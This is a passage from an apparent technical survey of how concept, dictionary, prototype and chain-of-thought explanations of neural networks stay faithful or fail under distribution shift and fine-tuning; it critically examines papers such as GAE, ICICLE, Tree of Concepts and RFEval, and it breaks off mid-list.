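*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) directly measures whether concept scores match their names. In their definition, the part of the model that produces these scores is faithful if it predicts the true concepts in the task's images as accurately as possible. This differs from Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, since a model could rely heavily on a score that has the wrong name.

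Their main test used synthetic images of single objects with known colours, shapes and textures. They trained the concept scores on several sources of labels, then trained a final classifier on those scores. For comparison, they replaced this classifier with the correct rule for deriving the class from the true concepts.

| Source of concept labels | Concept accuracy | Accuracy of trained classifier | Accuracy with correct rule |
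|---|---|---|---|
| Task images, true labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Visually different images, true labels | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Task images, 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Task images, labelled by CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Task images, labelled by DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Task images, labelled by Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained classifier compensated almost completely for wrong concept scores. CONDA could hide errors in the same way when it refits the weights after moving the concept directions.

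The scores don't need to measure meaningful concepts for the model to predict accurately. If a network's features vary in only m independent directions, the features can generally be reconstructed from m random projections, so a classifier can recover the original predictions from those projections. On CIFAR-100, models with named concepts were only slightly more accurate than models with the same number of random ones.

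Schmalwasser and colleagues also explain that 25% random label errors did little harm because random errors tend to cancel out during training, unlike systematic ones. If a labelling model reports a boat in every image that contains water, for example, the "boat" score will partly depend on whether water is present. The same argument applies to CONDA's class labels. On Waterbirds, its linear labelling classifier was trained on images in which the background always matched the bird, so its errors on the target images probably depend on the background, and refitting would train the concept model to reproduce them.

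To detect systematic errors, Schmalwasser and colleagues measure the correlation between label errors and the network's features. They prefer Grounding DINO on this criterion because its average correlation was the lowest, at 0.142, compared with 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3. But with the correct rule, DINOv3 was the most accurate of the three and Grounding DINO the least, so a low correlation is not enough to establish that the concepts are accurate.

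A large change in a concept's direction does not prove that the concept has lost its meaning. The model trained with random label errors had 98% concept accuracy, even though the average cosine between its concept directions and the true ones was only 0.02.

### Estimating concept errors without concept labels

Schmalwasser and colleagues use a result from domain adaptation theory to bound the error when a model learns its concepts on one set of images and applies them to another:

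error on task images ≤ error on training images + ½d + Ω + λ*

Here d measures how different the two sets are, Ω accounts for limited data, and λ* is the lowest combined error that a single set of concept directions can achieve on both. The paper estimates d by training a classifier to tell the two sets apart. If the classifier's error rate is ε, d is about 2(1 − 2ε), which is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it is always right.

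The bound provides little assurance. The average error can't exceed 1 when scores and labels both lie between 0 and 1, and ½d is already 0.8 if the classifier is wrong 10% of the time. But the estimate is useful for ranking datasets. Across pairs of the four synthetic image sets, its correlation with the measured concept errors was above 0.9.

The argument treats λ* as negligible because it assumes covariate shift, under which P(c | x), the probability of a concept given an image, does not change. But λ* could still be large even if the meaning of "stripes" stayed the same. People could agree on which images contain stripes while no single direction in the network's features detected both broad painted stripes and fine woven ones.

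A hospital could use the estimate to check whether its concepts are likely to work on a new scanner. The estimate would not show whether CONDA had repaired or damaged those concepts, because d depends on the pretrained features, which CONDA doesn't change.

### Masking and amplifying concepts

A concept score can also carry information beyond the concept itself, and concept leakage occurs when the classifier uses this extra information to predict the class. Suppose a "brown wings" score is usually 0.92 for sparrows and 0.88 for wrens. It correctly indicates brown wings for both, but the classifier can use the small difference to tell the species apart. Fine-tuning with class labels alone may increase leakage, because any information that helps predict the class can lower the loss.

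*Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification* (He, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that avoids retraining. It uses a few images from the new setting with class labels but no concept labels, so it needs slightly more information than TTA. For each class, the method compares the new concept scores with the mean and standard deviation from the original validation data. A concept is suspect for a class if its scores vary much more than before. If a concept is suspect for more than half of the classes, the method sets its score to 0. It doubles the scores of other suspect concepts if the original model usually found them in the relevant class.

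The final classifier is linear, so doubling a concept's score has the same effect as doubling its weight for every class. The method therefore changes how much each concept affects the prediction, but not how the model detects it.

The table compares the method with fine-tuning. The method used four labelled images per class in both tests, while fine-tuning used eight in the skin test and four in the blood-cell test.

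| Test | Data | Unadapted | He and colleagues | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin images, accuracy | New | 65.7 | 70.3 | 69.7 |
| | Original | 75.3 | 74.5 | 61.4 |
| Blood cells, F1 | New | 10.2 | 22.9 | 75.8 |
| | Original | 99.7 | 99.7 | 69.9 |

On skin images, the method slightly outperformed fine-tuning and preserved much more of the original accuracy. On these blood cells, it also preserved the original performance, but it did too poorly on the new data to be useful.

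One reviewer of He and colleagues' paper objected that the concept explanations remain unreliable after a large shift. A second suspected leakage, because the study trained the concept detector and classifier together, and suggested replacing predicted concepts with true ones. He and colleagues replied that using true concepts on the skin images improved every model except the fine-tuned ones, which improved very little or got worse. This satisfied the second reviewer. The first still recommended rejection, but the conference accepted the paper.

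Like the concept corrections discussed earlier, this result is evidence for the classifier but not for the predicted scores, so the first objection stands. If a suspect concept's score is wrong, masking helps by removing the concept from the explanation, but doubling the score gives the error more influence. The scores may also vary more because of real differences between patients, as the new skin dataset includes more skin tones and uncommon diseases. He and colleagues had concept labels for both skin datasets, so comparing the predicted concepts with those labels would have tested the objection directly.

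### Correcting predictions with fixed concepts

*TIDE* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi) hides parts of the image at test time instead of changing the model or its concepts. During training, the model learns to locate concepts such as a bird's beak and feathers. *TIDE* then stores a signature for each concept, its average feature vector across the training images.

At test time, TIDE locates the concepts of the predicted class and compares their features with the stored signatures. If the cosine similarity is below 0.9, it hides the regions that most influenced the prediction and classifies the image again, repeating this up to ten times. The published algorithm accepts a new prediction as soon as one of that class's concepts matches its signature.

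On PACS, a benchmark of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, this correction raised average accuracy from 73.7% to 80.0%. When the model learned from photographs and classified sketches, accuracy rose from 74.8% to 82.3%. TIDE kept its original predictions for 72.2% of the sketches, and 93.8% of these were correct. For the other 27.8%, the figures imply that accuracy rose from about 25% to 52.5%. The signatures therefore identified doubtful predictions well, but nearly half of the predictions that TIDE tried to correct were still wrong.

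Because the weights and signatures are fixed, the meaning of "beak" cannot drift during adaptation. But TIDE uses shared features to predict classes and concepts separately, whereas a concept bottleneck predicts the class from the concepts. A beak can therefore match its signature even if the model did not use it to identify the bird. A removal test on the beak could check whether the model used it.

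## Can an explanation fail when the model itself has not changed?

Even if nobody adapts a model, its explanations can become less faithful when the inputs change. For example, the explanations may come from a second network, the explainer, which learned to describe the model's internal activations on familiar data. New inputs may produce activations that it describes badly. Lim and colleagues propose repairing the explainer without changing the model. Their method, the Geometry-Adaptive Explainer (GAE), doesn't affect predictions or accuracy, so it should be judged by whether it makes the explanations more faithful.

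### How a dictionary describes an activation

At each layer, a language model represents a token (a word or part of one) as an activation vector h, which has 768 entries in GPT-2 Small. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) turns h into a list of feature strengths z and then tries to rebuild h from them. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, use the simplest version:

z = ReLU(Eh + b), ĥ = Dz

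E and b are learned, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Each column of the dictionary D is the direction for one feature. Training minimizes

‖h − Dz‖² + λ Σ zⱼ

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalizes the SAE for using many features at once. A transcoder has the same structure, but it takes the input to one of the model's processing blocks and reconstructs the block's output, so its features describe a step in the computation.

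Suppose a dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can describe the activation (1.2, 1.6) exactly as either 2 times the third direction, or 1.2 times the first plus 1.6 times the second. The strengths add up to 2 in the first description and 2.8 in the second, so training favours the single feature. If activations like this had never occurred in training, the dictionary would probably lack the third direction, and the explanation would use two features instead of one.

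Suresh and colleagues trained a small version of GPT-2 on children's stories without typing errors. When they put a typing error in every word of the input, the SAE used nearly 30% more features. They conclude that the model infers spurious concepts from unfamiliar text. But some of the extra features may come from the SAE itself, if it has no single direction for an unfamiliar activation and combines several instead.

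### The faithfulness gap

Lim and colleagues describe the mismatch geometrically. They start from the second-moment matrix

M = E[hhᵀ]

which averages hhᵀ over many inputs. For any direction u of length 1, uᵀMu is the average squared activation along u. The top r eigenvectors of M are the r perpendicular directions that together carry the most activation, and they span what Lim and colleagues call the active subspace. They summarize the dictionary similarly, by the r directions that account for most of the length of its columns (its top left singular vectors).

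A projector Π is a matrix that keeps the part of a vector inside a subspace and removes the rest. The faithfulness gap is the distance between the projectors for the dictionary and for the active subspace on the new data:

Δ = ‖Π_new − Π_dict‖_F

The subscript F means the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The gap is 0 when the subspaces coincide and √(2r) when they are perpendicular.

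Suppose h has two dimensions and r = 1. On the training text, the average squared activation is 4 along the horizontal axis and 1 along the vertical axis, and the dictionary's main direction is horizontal. New text rotates this pattern by 30 degrees. The projectors are then

Π_dict = [[1, 0], [0, 0]], Π_new = [[0.75, 0.433], [0.433, 0.25]]

and the gap is √(0.25² + 0.433² + 0.433² + 0.25²) = 0.71. For a rotation by θ, it is √2 sin θ, which reaches its maximum of 1.41 at 90 degrees.

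The paper's first proposition limits the gap when the dictionary matches the active subspace of the training data:

Δ ≤ (2/γ) ‖M_new − M_train‖_F

where γ is the difference between the r-th and the next eigenvalue of M_train. In the example, γ is 3 and the matrices differ by 2.12, so the limit is 1.41. This is uninformative, because the gap can never be larger than that anyway. A large change in M also need not open a gap. If every activation doubled in length, M would quadruple but the active subspace would stay the same.

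The second proposition concerns the projection loss, L(Π) = E‖h − Πh‖², which measures how much of the activation lies outside a subspace:

(γ_new/2) Δ² ≤ L(Π_dict) − L(Π_new) ≤ ((λ₁ − λ_d)/2) Δ²

Here γ_new is the same eigenvalue difference for M_new, and λ₁ and λ_d are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of M_new. In the example, the loss is 4 sin² 30° + cos² 30° = 1.75 for the dictionary's direction and 1 for the best direction. The difference is 0.75, which equals both bounds. In higher dimensions the bounds usually differ, but if γ_new is positive, any gap causes some extra loss.

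Projection loss only roughly measures how well a dictionary describes an activation. The GPT-2 dictionaries have 24,576 directions in a 768-dimensional space, which is enough to span all of it, so a dictionary may still be able to represent a direction outside its main subspace.

The assumption that the dictionary matches the active subspace on training data also fits transcoders better than SAEs. With r = 64, the largest possible gap is 11.31. The GPT-2 transcoder's gap was 5.89 on training data and 9.97 on the adversarial text described below. The SAE's gap was already 9.76 on training data and rose only to 10.95, so most of its mismatch existed before the shift.

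### Rotating and refitting the dictionary

GAE changes the dictionary in two steps, using about 2,000 unlabelled prompts from the new data to estimate the active subspace.

1. **Rotation.** GAE computes D̃ = U_new T U_dictᵀ D. The columns of U_dict and U_new are the main directions of the dictionary and of the new activations. Multiplying D by U_dictᵀ keeps only the part of each feature direction inside the dictionary's main subspace. T rotates the result, and U_new places it in the new active subspace. GAE chooses the T that keeps D̃ closest to D. This is an orthogonal Procrustes problem, which has an exact solution.
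2. **Refit.** GAE keeps the feature strengths z fixed and adjusts the directions to reconstruct 2,048 activation vectors from the new data. It adds penalties for leaving the new active subspace and for moving away from D̃. This is a form of ridge regression, so it also has a direct solution.

The penalty for moving away from D̃ is essential because there are far fewer activation vectors than features. A feature that never appears in the sample keeps its rotated direction.

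### Results on three kinds of text

Lim and colleagues tested GAE under temporal shift, using web text from after each model's training cutoff (FineWeb); domain shift, using financial filings (Edgar); and adversarial shift, using prompts designed to induce hallucinations (HaluEval). The baselines that involved further training were fine-tuning the explainer, retraining it from scratch, adding a second dictionary for what the first fails to reconstruct (SAEBoost), and retraining on text generated by the model (FaithfulSAE).

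The table gives normalised comprehensiveness (nComp), the logit drop from removing the top 32 features as a share of the drop from removing all features. The baseline column shows the best score among the four trained methods in each setting. The last column gives |ΔCE|, which is how much the model's prediction loss changes when the explainer's reconstruction replaces the real activation.

| Explainer | Text | nComp, unadapted | nComp, best trained baseline | nComp, GAE | \|ΔCE\|, unadapted → GAE |
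|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 transcoder | FineWeb | 1.017 | 1.476 | 1.494 | 0.0281 → 0.0167 |
| | Edgar | 1.025 | 1.542 | 1.618 | 0.0201 → 0.0009 |
| | HaluEval | 0.737 | 0.921 | 0.963 | 0.0473 → 0.0014 |
| Pythia-1.4B transcoder | FineWeb | 1.091 | 1.315 | 1.354 | 0.0278 → 0.0269 |
| | Edgar | 0.828 | 1.297 | 1.652 | 0.0300 → 0.0230 |
| | HaluEval | 1.021 | 1.530 | 1.693 | 0.0354 → 0.0276 |
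| GPT-2 SAE | FineWeb | 0.796 | 0.856 | 0.871 | 0.0185 → 0.0011 |
| | Edgar | 0.667 | 0.797 | 0.809 | 0.0089 → 0.0037 |
| | HaluEval | 1.134 | 1.276 | 1.303 | 0.0406 → 0.0017 |
| Pythia-1.4B SAE | FineWeb | 1.536 | 1.681 | 1.677 | 0.0216 → 0.0207 |
| | Edgar | 1.690 | 1.848 | 1.946 | 0.0170 → 0.0098 |
| | HaluEval | 1.425 | 1.880 | 1.885 | 0.0252 → 0.0163 |
| Llama-3.1-8B SAE | HaluEval | 0.789 | 0.791 | 0.794 | 0.0652 → 0.0602 |

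GAE had the highest nComp in all but one row, and it was much faster than training. It took 0.5 seconds for GPT-2, compared with about 39 minutes for retraining, and 2.9 seconds for Pythia, compared with about 4 hours. For Llama, it took about 30 seconds, compared with nearly five and a half hours for fine-tuning. These times exclude the search for good settings. Lim and colleagues chose GAE's settings separately for each kind of text, partly by checking nComp on held-out prompts, which could favour GAE over baselines without the same tuning. They used one random seed, and the gain on Llama is very small.

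The nComp scores are also hard to interpret when they exceed 1. Suppose the top features add 5 to a token's logit and the others subtract 2, for a total of 3. Removing the top features lowers the logit by 5, so nComp is 5/3, or 1.67. If a repair changed the contributions to +7 and −4, the total would still be 3, but nComp would rise to 2.33 only because the features cancelled each other more. In one comparison, the GPT-2 transcoder's nComp on HaluEval was higher with 512 activation vectors than with 2,048 (1.034 against 0.963), even though its |ΔCE| was much worse (0.0383 against 0.0014).

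Lim and colleagues also report a score called nAOPC, which averages the same kind of logit drop over eight different counts of removed features. Edin and colleagues use the same name for a score that requires searching for the best and worst possible rankings, which Lim and colleagues do not do.

The results provide little evidence that shift made the explanations less faithful. On unseen text from the training corpora, nComp was 1.011 for the unadapted GPT-2 transcoder and 0.746 for Pythia's. On shifted text, five of the six transcoder scores were higher, and only GPT-2's score on HaluEval was lower. The size of the gap doesn't explain that drop. With r = 64, the gap was almost as large on Edgar (9.79) as on HaluEval (9.97), but nComp was 1.025 on Edgar and 0.737 on HaluEval. Different texts may have different chance levels, as Chrysostomou and Aletras found with product reviews, so a comparison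 with randomly chosen features would help.

GAE also raised nComp on the familiar text, to 1.109 for GPT-2 and 0.820 for Pythia. Lim and colleagues suggest that even a sample from the same corpus has its own geometry that GAE can adapt to. For GPT-2, the gains on shifted text were two to six times as large as the gain on familiar text, which is better evidence that GAE corrects something specific to the shift.

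### Zero gap, lower faithfulness

Lim and colleagues tested each of the two steps alone on the GPT-2 transcoder and HaluEval to separate their effects. They used r = 32, for which the largest possible gap is 8.

| Version | Gap | nComp |
|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 7.63 | 0.74 |
| Rotation only | 0 | 0.44 |
| Refit only | 5.88 | 0.85 |
| Both | 1.59 | 0.96 |

Rotation closed the gap completely but gave the worst nComp of the four. Refitting alone closed less than a quarter of the gap but produced half of the full method's gain in nComp and about 90% of its improvement in |ΔCE|. Aligning the subspaces is therefore not enough to make an explanation faithful, although it gives the refit a better starting point.

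The rotation probably does damage because it discards everything outside the dictionary's main subspace. Suppose two features in the earlier example have directions (2, 0.5) and (2, −0.5). Their main shared direction is horizontal, so with r = 1 the rotation drops the vertical parts and turns both features into (1.73, 1). The subspace is now perfectly aligned, but the explainer can no longer distinguish the two features. In the ablation, the rotation mapped 24,576 directions into 32 dimensions.

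The GPT-2 SAE results support this explanation. The version of GAE reported there used only the rotation, and nComp rose on all three kinds of text. But Lim and colleagues kept 512 of the 768 dimensions, so the rotation discarded much less.

Lim and colleagues state in their conference abstract that the gap "controls OOD faithfulness degradation" (OOD means out of distribution). The ablation contradicts this if nComp measures faithfulness. In the full paper, they make the narrower claim that the gap bounds the extra projection loss, which the second proposition proves.

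### The same activations with different effects

GAE leaves the encoder, the part that computes z, unchanged. Each input therefore activates the same features with the same strengths before and after the repair, and the cosine similarity between the two lists of strengths is exactly 1. But the features' directions have changed, so their effects on the output may have changed too.

The direct contribution of feature j to the logit of token t is

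zⱼ (dⱼ · vₜ)

where dⱼ is the feature's direction and vₜ is the vector that the model uses to score the token. Suppose zⱼ = 2, dⱼ = (1, 0) and vₜ = (0.5, −1). The feature adds 1 to the logit. If the repair rotates dⱼ by 30 degrees to (0.87, 0.5), the feature subtracts 0.13 instead, although its activation is still 2.

Lim and colleagues give a real example from a prompt whose next word is "American". They measured how much more three features contributed to nationality words than to unrelated words. The total was −0.55 with the original dictionary and +1.39 with the repaired one. The repaired explanation makes more sense, but the comparison favours it because they selected the features by their effect in the repaired dictionary.

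A fairer test selected features for nationalities, first names and professions using only the original dictionary and familiar text. On new HaluEval prompts, 93–96% of these features' contributions kept the same sign after the repair, and old and new contributions correlated at 0.86 to 0.93. The repair therefore mostly preserved these features' effects, but the test covered only nine of the 24,576 features.

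Feature names could also become inaccurate. They come from the inputs that activate each feature, and GAE doesn't change which inputs those are, so a feature called "nationality" would keep its name even if its new direction made nationality words less likely.

### Sparse features on new inputs

Freezing the encoder also limits what GAE can repair. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found an SAE feature for "mentions of living rooms" that detected the phrase in English text with an AUC of 0.99. When they translated the text into French, the AUC fell to 0.64, and the feature did not respond to the French phrase at all. A feature with a strength of 0 contributes nothing, whatever its direction in the dictionary, so changing the dictionary cannot fix this. The feature's name was also too broad, because the feature responded much more to the English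 phrase than to its translations.

Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict a property of the text from the model's activations. On eight datasets with shifted inputs, probes that used sparse autoencoder (SAE) features often did worse than those that used the raw activations. Removing features that looked irrelevant recovered only a little of the loss, which suggests that the relevant features often failed to transfer.

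In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found the same pattern when they trained probes to detect harmful requests. A probe on about 20 SAE features worked well on familiar data but clearly worse on new kinds of prompt, while a probe on the raw activations was nearly perfect on both. A probe on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse on the new prompts, so the SAE was losing relevant information. Fine-tuning the SAE on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

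Probes on raw activations can also be unreliable. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) tested probes for whether a question was answerable. SAE features transferred inconsistently between datasets, but the performance of raw-activation probes also varied widely. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) found that probes for whether a statement is true became less accurate as the statements became less typical, even when the model still answered correctly. A hospital or company that monitored a model with such a probe could therefore become unable to track the model's reasoning even though the model's accuracy had not changed.

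A probe's success is weak evidence about what the model uses. Klindt (2026) argues in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that an accurate linear probe doesn't prove that a vision model represents a property as a single direction, and recommends three further tests, one of which uses shifted data.

Some failures come from new combinations of familiar concepts. In a toy example, *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) trained on data that paired concept 1 with concept 2 and concept 2 with concept 3, then tested on concepts 1 and 3 together. SAEs failed even when their training included the true concept values. Sparse coding, which searches for the best combination of features separately for each input, recovered all three concepts. This suggests improving feature selection could sometimes help more than changing the features' directions.

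Even small changes in presentation can alter which features respond. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) varied the context, formatting and wording of 1,000 prompts and examined 27 SAEs on eight language models. In all 27, adding context or a format wrapper caused larger recurring changes than small edits did. The features they selected on some variants moved in the same direction 95% of the time on new variants, compared with 76% for randomly chosen features. The changes are therefore systematic, but they may accurately reflect changes inside the model, so they don't prove that the explanations have failed.

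### Reconstruction error as a warning

Reconstruction error can reveal some failures without labels. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) used it to decide when to steer a vision model with SAE features, because steering can reduce accuracy on inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly. It measured this error as the share of variation in the activations that the reconstruction misses. A value above 1 means that the SAE does worse than always predicting the average activation.

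A low reconstruction error is less informative, because it does not show whether each concept still corresponds to a single feature. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) study a linear autoencoder whose underlying model changes. They derive nearly the same bounds as Lim and colleagues' second proposition and show that the autoencoder has the same kind of ambiguity as the linear concept model described earlier. For example, rotating its features by 45 degrees could change a concept's strengths from (1, 0) to (0.71, 0.71), spreading the concept across two features without affecting the reconstruction. An SAE's sparsity penalty discourages such spreading but does not rule it out, so a repaired dictionary's individual features need to be tested as well as its reconstruction error.

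## What do fine-tuning and repeated updates do to explanations?

Fine-tuning may change every weight, so it can alter the basis for a model's predictions more than the lighter methods of test-time adaptation. Engineers may repeat it whenever new classes or patient groups appear. Most studies of these updates measure how much an explanation changes. Studies of written reasoning in language models come closer to testing faithfulness, because researchers can edit the reasoning and see whether the answer changes with it.

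### Prototypes that drift between tasks

Rymarczyk, van de Weijer and colleagues (2023), in *ICICLE*, trained a prototype model to recognize 200 bird species in four stages. Each stage added new species, and the model could no longer use the photographs from earlier stages. After later stages, a prototype from the first stage sometimes matched a different part of the same image. They call this interpretability concept drift and define it as

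ICD = average over positions (i, j) of |s_old(i, j) − s_new(i, j)|

where s_old and s_new are the prototype's similarity to the image at each position before and after the latest stage.

Suppose the image has 7 × 7 positions, and a prototype has a similarity of 5 at the bird's eye and 1 everywhere else. If training lowers the similarity at the eye to 1 and raises it to 5 on a branch, the drift is 8/49, or 0.16. But a drop of 0.16 at every position gives the same drift, even though the prototype still matches the eye best. Rymarczyk and colleagues therefore also used intersection over union to measure the overlap between the regions highlighted before and after later stages.

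ICICLE reduces drift by adding a penalty to the training loss:

L = Σ |s_old(i, j) − s_new(i, j)| × S(i, j)

S is 1 where the old similarity was highest and 0 elsewhere. In the main experiments, it was 1 at only the best of the 49 positions. The penalty would therefore discourage the move from the eye to the branch. But if the eye's similarity stayed at 5 and the branch's rose to 7, the penalty would be 0, even though the model uses the best match, which would now be the branch.

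The table compares ICICLE with plain fine-tuning, a frozen feature extractor and two general methods for reducing forgetting, EWC and LwM. EWC protects weights that were important for earlier tasks, and LwM keeps the new model's behaviour close to the old model's. For the accuracy figures, the model was given the stage each test example came from and chose only among that stage's species.

| Method | Mean overlap | Accuracy on first group | Accuracy on last group |
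|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.151 | 0.7% | 75.9% |
| LwM | 0.325 | 19.5% | 77.2% |
| EWC | 0.334 | 24.4% | 60.2% |
| ICICLE | 0.728 | 52.3% | 72.3% |
| Frozen network | Unchanged | 80.6% | 45.5% |

Plain fine-tuning destroyed both the old explanations and the old predictions, so checking accuracy on the first group would have revealed the problem. Used alone, the penalty also raised average accuracy over the stages from 21.6% to 55.9%. The frozen network preserved its explanations perfectly but learned the last group worst, so high overlap is useful only if the model can still learn.

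ICICLE's high overlap mainly shows that the penalty works, because the overlap measure and the penalty use the same similarity maps. It does not show that the prediction depends on the highlighted eye. The penalty also uses only images from the current stage, so it directly controls an old prototype's response to new species but not to the species the prototype came from.

Another step in ICICLE changes predictions but not similarity maps, so the overlap does not measure its effect. Similarities to older prototypes fall during training, so after the last stage Rymarczyk and colleagues add a constant to the class scores of each earlier group. This raised accuracy on the first group from 2.8% to 25.5% when the model had to choose among all 200 species.

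### Fixed concept definitions

In *Tree of Concepts*, Cho, Li and colleagues (2026) prevent concept definitions from drifting by training a shallow decision tree on the first batch of patient records and then freezing it. Each leaf of the tree is a concept defined by up to four rules, such as "over 60 and high blood pressure". A neural network learns to predict a patient's leaf from the raw data, and a linear layer predicts the outcome from the network's probabilities for all the leaves. Later updates retrain the network and the linear layer on a mixture of new and stored records.

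The method performed slightly better than the alternatives. For predicting deaths in intensive care from records of successive periods, its AUC averaged 0.82 on the current period and 0.78 on earlier ones. The best alternative, a set of boosted decision trees that also used stored records, reached 0.81 and 0.76.

Cho and colleagues conclude that the explanations do not drift across updates. The definitions do stay fixed, but the network can still assign a patient to the wrong one. The network's most probable leaf matched the tree's leaf for 81–91% of patients, depending on the dataset. For the other 9–19%, the explanation cites a combination of rules that does not fit the patient, such as "over 60" for someone aged 50. When Cho and colleagues removed the part of the loss that trains the network to match the tree, agreement fell from 0.89 to 0.60, so freezing the tree is not enough to keep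 the network's concepts accurate.

High agreement also does not show which inputs the network uses. The network receives all the patient's data, including features that the leaf's rules do not mention. If high blood pressure usually accompanies poor kidney function, the network could identify the leaf from kidney function and still be right for most patients. Testers could check for this by changing one feature at a time. If the network follows the rules, its predicted leaf should change when blood pressure crosses the threshold, but not when only kidney function changes.

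Tree of Concepts has an advantage over image models such as those CONDA adapts because it can calculate the correct leaf for any new patient. Cho and colleagues found that using these leaves instead of the network's predictions made little difference to performance. A system that used the calculated leaves would always cite rules that fit the patient. However, retraining the linear layer could still turn a leaf from evidence for a disease into evidence against it. Fixed rules may also become less useful if doctors redefine the disease.

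### Attention and representations in fine-tuned CLIP

Fine-tuning can damage abilities that the new task does not test. *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP* (Xia, 2026) fine-tuned CLIP on either satellite images or pet photographs, then measured how well it could still classify everyday images from CIFAR-100 using only text descriptions of the classes. It compared full fine-tuning, which updates the whole image encoder, with LoRA, which keeps the original weights and trains small additions to them.

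Xia also measured how widely the model spread its attention over the image, using the entropy of the attention shares across patches. Entropy does not depend on which patches receive the attention, so shares of (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1) both have an entropy of 0.94, even if the first patch shows a cat and the second shows a sofa.

The study covered 80 runs, with four learning rates and five random seeds for each combination of method and dataset. CLIP's accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 60.2% before fine-tuning. After training on satellite images, it averaged 11.3% with full fine-tuning and 45.1% with LoRA. After training on pets, it averaged 8.5% with full fine-tuning and 58.0% with LoRA, although LoRA's average includes runs at the lowest learning rate, where it barely learned to classify pets. Within each dataset, runs that kept attention broader tended to retain more accuracy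 on CIFAR-100, with correlations of 0.61 for satellite images and 0.90 for pets.

The relationship between the change in entropy and retained accuracy was much weaker across different settings. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning*, pooled 48 new runs on the same two datasets and found a rank correlation of 0.36. Retained accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.96 with CKA, which compared the adapted model's internal features with the original model's. On satellite images, the best full fine-tuning and LoRA settings each raised entropy by about 1%, but full fine-tuning retained 41.2% of CLIP's original CIFAR-100 accuracy and LoRA retained 86.4%.

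Xia suggests that whether attention broadens or narrows depends on the task. Attention usually broadened for satellite images, where texture across the whole image identifies the class, and narrowed for pets, where a single object does. The prediction held on two further datasets, one of textures and one of traffic signs. In the later layers, which mostly determined the overall direction, attention broadened in seven of eight settings for textures and in none of the eight for traffic signs.

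CKA is therefore a useful warning that a model may have lost other abilities, and it needs only a few hundred unlabelled images. The sample was too small to establish that CKA works better than simpler measures, such as the change in the weights. CKA also does not identify the features behind a pet classifier's decisions and, as explained earlier, would not change if adaptation swapped two named concepts. Xia similarly treats attention as a description of the model's structure rather than a causal explanation.

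### When do attributions stop changing?

*Reasoning Stabilization Point* (Dhayalkar, 2026) tracked attributions during fine-tuning by scoring the importance of every word in the same 500 examples after each epoch (one pass through the training data). It defined drift as 1 minus the rank correlation between the scores from successive epochs. The "reasoning stabilization point" is the first epoch at which the average drift over two epochs is no higher than the run's median drift.

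Dhayalkar trained two small language models on two tasks for five epochs, using three random seeds. Every run stabilized at epoch 3, but this is not strong evidence because the definition of stabilization guarantees that result whenever drift falls steadily. Five epochs give four drift values, and their median is the average of the middle two, which belong to epochs 3 and 4. Drifts of 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05 have a median of 0.15, which puts stabilization at epoch 3. Drifts of 0.40, 0.39, 0.38 and 0.37 also give epoch 3, although the attributions have hardly begun to settle.

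In a second, more informative experiment, Dhayalkar added a marker word to 80% of the training examples and none of the validation examples. The marker matched each example's correct label. The share of attribution on the marker peaked near the stabilization point, so attributions can settle while the model relies heavily on a shortcut. Peak validation accuracy was only 1.3 to 4.4 points lower than without the markers, so accuracy alone was a fairly weak sign of the shortcut. Dhayalkar suggests that stopping training near the stabilization point could make models more robust, but does not test this.

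Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity*, compare regions of input space instead of individual words. They look for a region where the model usually gives a certain output and outside which it usually doesn't. They then measure how much the input region, the selected features and the output range overlap before and after fine-tuning. On two-dimensional synthetic data, the average overlap was 0.73 after conservative fine-tuning, 0.57 after medium and 0.59 after aggressive. This score describes the model's behaviour directly, but such a small demonstration is weak evidence about large models.

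### Written reasoning before and after fine-tuning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text may not reflect how the model reached its answer, though users may take it as an explanation. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues tested whether answers depend on the written reasoning by adding mistakes to it or paraphrasing it and checking whether the answer changed.

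Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, applied similar tests before and after fine-tuning. They cut the reasoning off after 25%, 50% or 75% of its steps, or replaced the remaining steps with dots, and asked for an answer. If the answer stays the same, the missing steps probably had little influence on it. After fine-tuning on medical or common-sense questions, the 8-billion-parameter model Llama 3 generally gave the same answer more often, so its reasoning had become less faithful. Fine-tuning had little effect on GPT-4, whose answers often did not depend on the later steps even before fine-tuning.

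The medical and common-sense training examples contained answers without reasoning, which may have taught Llama to answer directly. In one medical example, the fine-tuned model kept repeating that pain and blurry vision were serious, which could not have helped it choose between five diagnoses. But agreement could also rise if fine-tuning made the model favour one answer letter regardless of the question. Testers could check for this by supplying reasoning from an unrelated question.

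Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, provide clearer evidence about different stages of training. They insert a flawed argument at the start of a model's reasoning and let the model continue. They count the model as faithful on a question if it meets three conditions:

1. Its original reasoning and answer support the same conclusion.
2. After the insertion, its reasoning and answer are still consistent, or it openly explains why it departs from the flawed argument.
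3. The insertion changes the conclusion of its reasoning or its final answer.

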